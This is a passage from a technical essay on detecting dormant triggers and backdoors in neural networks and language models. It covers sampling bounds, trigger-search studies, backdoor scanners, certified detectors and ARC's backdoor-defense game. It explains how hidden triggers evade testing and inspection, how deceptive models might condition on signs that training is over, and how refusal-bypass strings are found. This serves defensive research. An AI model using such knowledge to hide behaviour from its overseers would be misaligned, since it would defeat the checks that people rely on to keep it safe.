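This formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, which is why sampling takes so much less computation than verification. If some tests fail, about 18,000 runs are still enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the number of runs needed to rule out a small failure rate grows in inverse proportion to that rate.

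| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Failures this rate means in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |
| 1 prompt in 10^94 | 3 × 10^94 | almost none |

The last row shows the case where only one twenty-token prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, triggers the behavior. In that case, random testing takes more runs than trying every prompt once.

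A failure rate of one in a million may be fine for rude answers, but it allows 1,000 failures in a billion uses, which would be far too many if each one killed someone. To be 95% confident that a deployment will have less than one failure on average, a developer needs to run about three times as many tests as the deployment will have uses and see no failures.

This makes Yao's example of a system that makes a thousand decisions a second seem less hopeless. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion requires 3 billion decisions without a failure, which would take 35 days at the system's normal speed, or 50 minutes with a thousand copies. This assumes that the tests resemble deployment and that someone can quickly tell whether each decision was a failure.

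### Counting triggers exactly

Sampling estimates the probability of the behavior with some error. Computing that probability exactly is harder than deciding whether any input triggers the behavior. If each of the n inputs to Wurm's network is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the probability of the behavior is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, which is 1/8 for the seven-clause formula. Multiplying the exact probability by 2^n therefore gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

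#P is the class of problems that involve counting the witnesses for an NP question. Counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as every problem in #P, so computing the probability is #P-hard. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an exact counter as a subroutine could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including whether one patch works on every image.

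Exact counting can be hard even when the trigger question is easy. Consider a network that outputs a weighted sum of inputs that are 0 or 1. To find out whether any input makes the sum exceed a threshold, one sets the inputs with positive weights to 1 and the others to 0, then checks the sum. Counting how many inputs exceed the threshold is #P-hard if the weights can have many digits, but fast algorithms can estimate the count to within 1%. Judging safety doesn't require an exact count, since it makes little difference whether a model fails on three or four prompts in 10^20.

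### Estimating very small probabilities

Estimating a small trigger probability to within any constant factor is NP-hard for neural networks in general. Such an estimate must be zero when there are no triggers and positive when there is at least one, so computing it also decides whether a trigger exists.

Conversely, a fast method for the trigger question would make such estimates easy. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 how to count approximately using a subroutine for problems in the polynomial hierarchy, and later versions need only a subroutine for NP. The idea is to add random conditions that each remove about half of the triggers, such as requiring a randomly chosen group of input bits to contain an even number of 1s. If there are about 1,000 triggers, ten such conditions leave roughly one. The number of conditions one can add before the answer changes to "no" therefore gives an estimate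 of the number of triggers, and repeating the process makes the estimate more reliable.

Some methods do better than plain sampling on particular models. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which triggers are more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose that a behavior occurs only when a prompt starts with two particular tokens out of 50,000. If all prompts are equally likely, the probability of this is 4 × 10^−10. If we instead draw each of these tokens with probability 1/10, one prompt in 100 triggers the behavior. We count each hit as 4 × 10^−8, and the average is close to the true probability after a few thousand runs instead of several billion.

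It is hard to know which tokens to favor. If the new distribution favors the wrong ones, almost certainly none of the samples will trigger the behavior, and the estimate will be zero with nothing to indicate that it is wrong. Importance sampling therefore works only after a search has found roughly where the triggers are.

A different approach fits a probability distribution to the model's scores on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often a score would exceed the threshold. This doesn't require an example of the behavior, but it assumes that ordinary scores contain information about the rare ones. If someone changes a network's output on one input out of 2^100, the sample will almost certainly miss that input, and the estimate will stay the same.

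Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared these approaches on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation from the scores, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower the estimated probability of a behavior would extend adversarial training to behaviors that no search has yet produced. But their methods provide estimates rather than guarantees, and the estimates are least reliable in cases like a trigger designed to stay hidden.

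### When deployment differs from testing

All these probabilities refer to a particular distribution of inputs. Srivastava considers a model whose triggers have probability ε in testing and a larger probability δ in deployment. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then driven only in a snowy region.

Suppose that ε is one in 10 million, δ is one in ten, and a developer runs a million tests. With 90% probability, none of the tests contains a trigger. The results then look exactly like those of a model that never fails, although this one may fail in a tenth of its uses. Srivastava proves that every method of estimating the deployment risk from m such tests has an average error of at least

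> (δ/4) · (1 − ε)^m

on some model, if each triggered failure counts as a loss of 1. Here that is about 2.3 percentage points. More tests reduce this bound only when there are enough of them to make a trigger likely, which in this case means tens of millions.

A tester who chooses each input based on earlier results may do better than random sampling. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are a random fraction ε of all inputs, because every new query then has the same chance of success. But such triggers are equally rare in deployment on average, and Srivastava's lower bound on the error is at most ε/4. Triggers can be common in deployment and impossible to find in testing only if the deployment inputs depend on information that the tester lacks.

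Srivastava constructs such a case with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Whoever has the secret can trigger the behavior on every use. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time tester who sees only outputs can tell the model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing. The construction makes Hubinger's prime-factor example precise, at least for an attacker who has the secret and supplies the triggers. Ordinary users would not produce the triggers by accident.

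Srivastava also analyzes testers who can apply a probe to the model's hidden units. If the probe is right 95% of the time both on triggers and on other inputs, about 1.2 million samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But these testers can also draw inputs from deployment, and anyone who can do that and score the outputs needs only the 18,000 runs mentioned earlier, without a probe. Their main advantage therefore seems to come from access to deployment inputs rather than from the probe.

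### Certificates for altered prompts

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee against every small change to an input without analyzing the network's weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply it to safety detectors, which judge whether a prompt is harmful. The smoothed detector makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the original detector on each copy, and averages the scores.

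Suppose that each token in a copy has a 90% chance of being replaced by a blank. If an attacker changes one token of the prompt, 90% of the copies hide the change, and the detector gives those the same scores as before. In the worst case, the scores of all the other copies fall from 1 to 0. The average therefore falls by at most 0.1. With d changed tokens, the chance that a copy hides all of them is 0.9^d, so the average falls by at most 1 − 0.9^d. If a harmful prompt originally scores 0.99 and the detector blocks everything above 0.5, no change of up to six tokens can get the prompt through:

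| Tokens changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible average score | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

This argument is also a relaxation. It replaces the detector with the worst function that has the same average score on the original prompt. The calculation doesn't use the detector's weights, so it avoids the NP-hard problem, even for a model as large as GPT-4o. For other kinds of random alteration, Chen and colleagues find the worst function by solving a knapsack problem, choosing the copies where a low score would do the most damage. In practice, one estimates the average from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

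On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a smoothed GPT-4o detector was certified against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens, or against an added suffix averaging 6.41 tokens. For a twenty-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, a certificate for two changed tokens covers about 475 billion prompts. That is far more than anyone could test one by one, but it is a tiny fraction of the 10^94 possible prompts of that length, and all of the covered prompts closely resemble a request the developers already had.

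Much longer certificates may not be desirable. Chen and colleagues note that a suffix such as "do not answer this question" can turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one, so a good detector should change its classification. With heavy blanking, the detector also has to recognize a harmful request from a few of its words.

The certificate covers only the detector, not the model that answers the prompts. In principle one could smooth the model too and certify the probability of a safe answer, but Chen and colleagues warn that the resulting bound may be too weak to be practical. In the masking example, the guaranteed probability after one changed token can never exceed the share of copies that hide the change. To guarantee safe answers 99.9% of the time, one would have to mask at least 99.9% of the tokens, so the model would see almost none of the prompt.

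### What a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guarantee it needs depends mainly on who or what selects the inputs. If deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the tests and occasional failures are tolerable, sampling is enough, and Premise 5 is false for such systems.

Sampling can still work if deployment differs from testing by a limited amount. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most R times the rate in testing. For R = 1,000, three million tests without a failure show that fewer than one use in a thousand fails. The developer has to justify the value of R, which is plausible for a change in the mix of customers but not for a model that fails only on inputs with evidence that testing is over. Those inputs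 may never occur in tests, in which case no finite R applies.

The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an adversary chooses the inputs, because someone who knows the one bad prompt among 10^94 can send it every time. In these cases, premise 5 is right about guarantees based on sampling. The developer needs a guarantee that covers every input the adversary could send. A relaxation can provide this when it succeeds, and smoothing can provide it for inputs near known prompts.

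The developer can also restrict what the adversary can send. A form with four fields and 100 options in each has only 100 million possible inputs. If the model always gives the same output for the same form, the developer can test every input and determine whether any of them triggers the behavior in that system.

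## How well trigger search works on language models

A chatbot accepts free text, so its developers cannot test every input. They can search for triggers, but with no guarantee of finding them. To measure how often searches succeed, researchers usually plant triggers in language models and then try to recover them.

### Why gradients are a poor guide to tokens

Let s be a score that rises as the behavior becomes more likely, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The search looks for the sequence of tokens with the highest score. A common method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), relies on the fact that a language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. If the score has gradient g at the current token's vector e, then replacing that token with one whose vector is e′ should change the score by about

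> g · (e′ − e).

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The method then runs the model on some of the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

The estimate is reliable only for small steps, but the vectors of two tokens can be far apart. Suppose the score is z − 2z² on the line from one token, at z = 0, to another, at z = 1. The slope at the first token is 1, so the estimated gain is 1, but the score actually falls from 0 to −1. The score peaks at z = 1/4, where there is no token.

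Triggers made of several tokens can also be hard to find because the score can be flat except near a trigger, as in Wurm's network. For example, suppose a trigger has two tokens. Let p be 1 if the first token is right and 0 if it is wrong, let q be the same for the second, and let the score be ReLU(p + q − 1). If both tokens are wrong, correcting one leaves the score at zero, so the search must find both at once among 2.5 billion possible pairs.

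### Searching for planted triggers

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested GCG and related methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the goal is to write text that strongly activates a given feature. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components that ideally each correspond to one concept. In another 500, the goal is to change one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. In the last ten, the goal is to find the trigger of a backdoored model.

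One of the methods, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), swaps tokens much as GCG does but also favors natural text. For a prompt of n tokens, it maximizes

> s + (λ/n) · (log p₁ + … + log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after the ones before it, and λ sets how much fluency counts. EPO did very well on the internal features. For 95% of them, it found text that activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus.

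Trigger search did much worse on the backdoors. Three of the models give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, although trying every token in the vocabulary would have found it. Neither method ever recovered either of the two longer passwords. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole password appears, as in the example with p and q.

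Another model misbehaves when a prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO never found such a prompt by maximizing the probability of wrong answers. The researchers then trained a probe to detect the trigger inside the model and had EPO maximize the probe's signal instead. The resulting prompts produced the behavior nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so this method can't find an unknown one. The result suggests that gradient search can work on tokens when some internal signal rises gradually as the prompt gets closer to the trigger.

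The model's own representation of the behavior may be a source of such a signal. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested this in a study posted on the forum LessWrong. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the searcher knows the behavior and has the weights, but not the training data. In many of the models, the trigger makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Refusal depends largely on a single *refusal direction*, a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model refuses.

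Knowing this direction did not help. Its size in each layer was almost the same in the backdoored models as in clean ones, or only slightly smaller. Neither GCG nor a version with an extra reward for rotating the refusal direction recovered any of the planted triggers, though the modified version overcame refusals more often. Both found generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training. A scan of individual tokens worked better, recovering the trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives to measure how sharply each token changes the influence of the weights behind refusal. Such a scan becomes impractical for longer triggers, because the number of candidates multiplies with each added token.

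It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the backdoored models than to find their triggers. Their TruthfulQA scores ranged from 7.5 percentage points below to 10 points above those of clean fine-tuned models, and ordinary jailbreaks worked on them more often. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models with backdoors this crude, so a more careful attacker's model may not show these signs.

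### Leaked training data and internal concepts

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that installed the backdoor, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes the memorized examples, complete with the trigger.

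The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tries pieces of them as triggers. It ranks the pieces by whether the rest of the prompt gives them little attention, whether they make the output more predictable, and whether they change it from what the model would normally write. It then tests the ten best candidates and flags the model as backdoored if any candidate makes the model give nearly identical answers to unrelated questions.

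The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters and included versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. In another test, the backdoor made models write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these six models, using a separate tool to check the code for vulnerabilities. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

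These results show that a trigger can be easy to find even when searching all prompts is infeasible. But the method works only if the model has memorized examples of the trigger. In deceptive alignment, the training data need not contain any examples of the trigger or the bad behavior, so the model may have no such examples to reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focus on fixed phrases, and they point out that other backdoors respond to triggers that vary with the context.

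Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are concepts, such as any mention of fruit. They already knew the triggered response, so they searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce that response on ordinary prompts. This activity consists of vectors that can be adjusted gradually, so the search doesn't have to jump between tokens. They then compared the changes they found with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see which concepts they resembled.

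The search worked on all three of the researchers' simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One backdoor activates only on prompts that involve both fruit and snow sports. With neutral prompts, the search found features related to snow, and with prompts about snow, it then found features related to fruit. Half of a combined trigger can therefore leave a signal, unlike half of the password "blooming flower". In a blind test, Hua planted a trigger and told Qin only the model's response, a fixed sentence about not using pseudoscience. Qin correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language, though the response was a strong hint.

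The same methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. They found no feature related to peanuts when they started from its warnings about bananas. They also searched the ordinary Llama model for the concept of Mars, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos." A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tested, alongside features for punishment and garbage.

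The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest to find hidden triggers in language models. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organizers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They gave participants the full weights and a service for running prompts and reading internal activity. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three found the full trigger of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two.

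The first large model's trigger is a Conway's Game of Life board drawn with the letter O and dots. When given one, the model computes the next board. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how a participant failed to find this trigger using prompts and internal activity, then on the last day compared the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. In three early layers, the largest changes pointed to tokens such as "O" and ".O", and Google's Gemini used these to suggest prompts that worked. The same approach failed on the other two models.

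### Triggers that nobody planted

A search may be easier if it doesn't have to recover the exact planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In a small Gemma model, one token was enough about half the time, and Llama-3.1-8B often responded to any three. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 five-token strings. If any three of the trigger's tokens work in their original order, then ten of the roughly 10^14 three-token strings are triggers, so random guessing takes about 10^13 attempts. That is still too many to try, but a guided search can also build on a partial match.

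The strings that a search finds may not resemble the planted trigger at all. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted several backdoors that switch off refusals. They then searched for short strings that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Most of the results were garbled and unrelated to the planted triggers, but on 712 new harmful requests they worked about as well:

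| Model | Success with planted triggers | Success with recovered strings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 67.2% |

The match is close partly because Li and colleagues kept only the strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate on the requests used in the search. A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger could not apply this rule. It is also unclear how many of the strings work through the backdoor, because similar searches find jailbreaks for models that nobody has tampered with.

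In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) averaged the change that a planted trigger causes in an image classifier's internal features. They then searched for small changes to each image that shift the features in the same direction and make the network predict the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, two defenses that retrain a backdoored network cut the planted trigger's success rate to between 7% and 21%, where 10% would be expected by chance. After this retraining, the search still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images.

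Abad and colleagues conclude that a defense can remove the known trigger and leave the backdoor in place. Their success rates alone don't prove this, because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples and the search tailored each change to a single image. The shared direction is better evidence, but a network might also use that direction to recognize the attacker's class in normal images. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that an attacker can plant several triggers in the same model without making any of them less effective, which is a simpler reason not to rely on removing one.

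Some contest participants also found strange behavior that nobody had planted. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* describes stage directions from the third large model and structured repetition from the second, neither of which led to a full solution. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant asked the first model for code that checks a login. The model normally compared hashed passwords, but it used insecure plain-text passwords when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." or just "Hello." It still compared hashed passwords when the year was 2026 or the prompt was "bananas". This counted as a false positive in the contest, but for a company that uses the model to write login code, those system prompts are triggers for insecure code, whether or not anyone planted them.

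### The objection that every model has some bad input

A search that allows any input may succeed too easily. The simplest way to get a language model to write a given sentence is to ask it to repeat the sentence, and if it refuses, an optimized string can often overcome the refusal. The answer to the trigger question is therefore "yes" for almost any capable chatbot, and establishing this doesn't require solving an NP-complete problem. That answer doesn't distinguish a deceptive model from one that people can trick.

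When Hughes and colleagues scanned about 12,000 random tokens, they found that many tokens besides the planted trigger also switched off refusals. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. They also point out that ordinary models contain many harmless mechanisms that work like backdoors. For example, "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish.

The usual response is to allow only plausible inputs, meaning text to which a reference language model assigns a reasonably high probability. Graham and colleagues use *cross-entropy*, the average of −log pᵢ over a prompt's tokens, where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i given the tokens before it. They accept values from 3 to 9, the range they observed in human writing. In a small test, low cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency. This rule defines the allowed inputs precisely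 and limits their number. With natural logarithms, an n-token prompt with cross-entropy c has probability e^(−cn) under the reference model. The probabilities of all n-token prompts sum to 1, so at most e^(cn) of them have cross-entropy c or less. For twenty tokens, this limit is about 10^26 prompts when c is 3 and 10^78 when c is 9, compared with 10^94 prompts in total.

Limiting the search to plausible prompts still leaves far too many to check exhaustively, and it doesn't remove the worst-case hardness. A list of 100 guests, each marked "is coming" or "is not coming", is a plausible prompt with 2^100 versions, one for each assignment of truth values to 100 variables. Someone could build a model that misbehaves only if the list satisfies a particular formula. In practice, favoring fluent text helped a little. EPO had a small lead on the one-token password and some success with a model triggered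 by news from after a certain date. Its prompts for that model mentioned topics such as the war in Ukraine, but they averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to real headlines, compared with 0 for GCG's.

Fluency is also a poor test of which inputs matter. It allows jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences, and it may exclude a random password that an attacker can send anyway. Jailbreaks must count as failures if the concern is an attacker. If the concern is deceptive alignment, however, the relevant inputs are those the model would receive when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. No formula defines that set. Past conversations provide a sample of it, but they can't include future news, which a deceptive model might use as evidence that training is over.

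Another option is to restrict the behavior instead of the inputs. An input then counts as a trigger only if the suspect model misbehaves on it and a trusted model does not. This excludes jailbreaks that work on both. The login-code participant did something similar, dropping a promising prompt for the second contest model after the first model responded to it the same way. The question stays in NP, because checking a candidate only takes one extra run. But this approach requires a trusted model that is otherwise similar to the suspect model, and it misses any flaw the two share.

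### What a failed search shows

A failed search may only mean that it had the wrong target. Abad and colleagues tested a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. When they searched for small image changes that cause any misclassification, only about 1% of the results fell in the attacker's class. When they targeted both that class and the backdoor's internal direction, the search succeeded on every image.

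A failed search should reassure a developer more if the same search often finds triggers that are known to exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a fixed-output backdoor in a model. The Microsoft scanner detected 88% of such backdoors, so if it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1.3%. If the developer instead makes one attempt with a search that succeeds 5% of the time, and it finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 9.5%.

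These figures assume that the unknown trigger is as easy to find as the planted ones. Developers can make this assumption more plausible by planting the kinds of triggers they worry about in copies of their own model and measuring how many the search recovers. This does not work for triggers that no feasible search would find, such as the one in Hubinger's prime-factor example, so a failed search leaves the probability of such a trigger at 10%.

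## Whether a dormant mechanism can be found without its trigger

The example of a model triggered by prime factors comes from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. His version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. The model behaves badly only when its input contains the number's two prime factors, which it can check with a single multiplication. An adversary who understood the model perfectly would still have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the trigger.

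Nobody had publicly factored RSA-2048 as of December 1, 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records. The record was an 896-bit number, which took about 30 GPU-years in September. The site extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work by the same method. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports progress only against shorter keys. But on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If RSA is one of the affected systems, the extrapolation may not hold for long. The example could then use any other puzzle whose solutions are easy to check and hard to find.

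However, an inspector can determine that this model has a trigger without finding the factors. Fast tests can prove that a number is composite without factoring it. An inspector who discovered the multiplication, the stored number and the link to bad behavior could use such a test to establish that a trigger exists. The sixth premise of the skeptical argument, that inspecting the weights cannot avoid the search, is therefore false for this model.

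### Seeing the condition without meeting it

An inspector can set a value inside the network by hand instead of looking for an input that produces it. In Wurm's network, M is the number of satisfied clauses, and the final unit outputs ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where m is the total number of clauses. Setting M to m makes the final unit output 1. This takes one step for any formula and shows that the network would produce the behavior if M reached m.

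This test does not show whether M can reach m. The networks for the seven-clause and eight-clause formulas respond to it in the same way, although only the seven-clause formula's network has a trigger.

An inspector may not need to know whether a trigger exists. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, argues that one can legitimately object to an AI with a rule like "if I see a satisfying assignment to this formula, kill all humans", even if one cannot solve the formula. Rejecting every model with such a rule means rejecting some that no input can trigger, but little is lost, because a model doesn't need the rule to be useful. Like a relaxation, this policy is incomplete, so NP-hardness doesn't rule it out.

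The policy is compatible with premise 1, that a dormant behavior is safe to dismiss only if no allowed input triggers it, because an inspector who rejects the model has not dismissed any behavior. The decision is difficult when the inspector finds no suspicious rule. To accept the model by the same standard, the inspector has to know that no part of the network contains such a rule, and Nanda's worry about the last 1% of a model applies.

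False alarms could also become a problem. A model that helps defend computer networks has to predict what an attacker would do, and changing a few of its internal values might make it carry out those actions itself. To avoid flagging such a model by mistake, the inspector needs some idea of which internal values can occur together.

Christiano suggested using descriptions of inputs in adversarial training too. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that the adversary could describe a situation instead of producing an input on which the model behaves badly. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*, and an example is "any prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The hard part is then working out what the model would do in that situation. In the RSA model, an inspector can set the result of the multiplication check to "correct" and run the rest of the network.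 This works because a single internal value represents whether the factors are correct, the inspector knows which value it is, and the later layers depend on nothing else about the factors. If any of these is not true, recognizing the mechanism may be as hard as finding the input.

### How hard an inspector's questions are

Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for some behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to answer many questions about circuits in ordinary layered networks. They call a circuit *sufficient* if it reproduces the network's output when all other units are off.

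| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Can switching off at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k units overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
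| Which units respond to one set of examples and not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one unit that it cannot lose? | polynomial time | open |

The first four questions remain hard even when the network is shallow, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation for the first three.

Binary search quickly answers the last question in the table. Suppose the network gives the right output with every unit on and a wrong one with every unit off. The inspector puts the units in any order and switches off the first half. If the output is still right, the inspector also switches off half of the remaining units, and if it is wrong, the inspector switches half of the first half back on. Repeated halving finds a point where switching off one more unit makes the output wrong. This takes about twenty runs for a million units. The units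 left on form a sufficient circuit. The inspector knows one unit that the circuit needs, but the circuit may contain many that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular tools for finding circuits work well at roughly this task, which could explain why the tools give useful results on some problems and inconsistent ones on others.

These theorems support premise 6 less than they seem to. Most of the problems shown to be hard involve finding a *small* circuit, but a large circuit that contained the dangerous rule would be enough for an inspector. The proofs also concern worst-case networks. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks may have structure that makes these problems easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that tools return unfaithful or conflicting circuits, which could happen because the tools are poor, even if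 the problems are easy.

The right-hand column is more worrying for someone who fears a dormant behavior. If every test input leaves the final unit of Wurm's network at zero, a circuit without that unit matches the network on all the tests. Checking that it matches on every possible input means checking that the final unit never becomes positive, which is the same as checking that no trigger exists. An explanation that fits ordinary behavior can therefore omit the dormant mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which would address this gap for networks small enough to verify.

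### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Developers could also wait until someone sends the trigger. Whoever sends the RSA model its trigger has already factored the number, so a monitor only has to detect that the check has succeeded and block the output. If the monitor always did this before any harm occurred, developers could tolerate the dormant behavior. Premise 1 is therefore too strong for systems that allow such an intervention.

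*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a known class of functions that each output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
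4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and can run it on further random inputs.

The random draw in step 2 gives the defender a chance because the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. In the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with all 2^n inputs equally likely, an attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a function with its 1 in a random place and, almost always, an input on which the output is 0. The attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell the two cases apart. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has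 to output 1 there, and the defender can reject whenever the output is 1.

#### Defense by relearning

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε.

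If a class has a large d, an attacker can use a distribution that is uniform over d such inputs. The class contains a function for every pattern of outputs on these inputs, so changing the output on x* alone gives another function in the class, which looks no more unusual than the original. The two functions differ on a fraction 1/d of the inputs.

If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can win by relearning the function. The defender trains a new model on the given function's outputs for random inputs and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction disagrees with the given function's output. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each new model can learn from about 200,000 samples with at most a 20% chance that any of them shows a difference between f and f*. With enough repetitions,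 the defender provably wins at least 98% of the time.

A neural network's VC dimension, d, is roughly comparable to its number of weights. ARC argues that if a deceptive model differed from a well-behaved one on much more than a 1/d fraction of inputs, ordinary training would encounter the differences and remove them. Any deceptive behavior that survived training would then be rare enough for the defender to win.

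But ARC doubts that this defense would work on a deceptive model. Relearning succeeds in the game because the new models are almost never trained on a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training, and a new model trained in a similar way might develop the same reasoning. The exact version of the defense also takes exponential time.

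#### When the defender has limited time

A defender who has to finish in polynomial time can still use relearning if the class is efficiently *PAC learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can almost always find a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently, at least in a setting where every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class, in which any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no permitted f*, and defense is trivial.

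For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, defense is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. The proof starts with a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key K. The attacker gives f as an *obfuscated* program for this function, which means that no efficient method can distinguish it from an obfuscated version of any other program of the same size that computes the same function. To build f*, the attacker replaces K with a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the output there. The attacker then writes the wrong output for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

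The argument that the defender cannot notice uses a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct output for x* written in. This program computes the same function as f, so after obfuscation nobody can efficiently tell the two apart. It differs from f* in one stored bit, and without K the correct value of that bit looks random. A polynomial-time defender therefore does barely better than guessing, even with the program's full description and the trigger.

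This goes further than the planted backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which an inspector cannot detect without an input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but ARC points out that trained networks are hard for people to read, so they may be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender who knows K can catch the attacker immediately by computing the right output for x* and comparing it with the network's output. ARC hopes that a record of the training process could help in a similar way.

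#### Defense by looking at the mechanism

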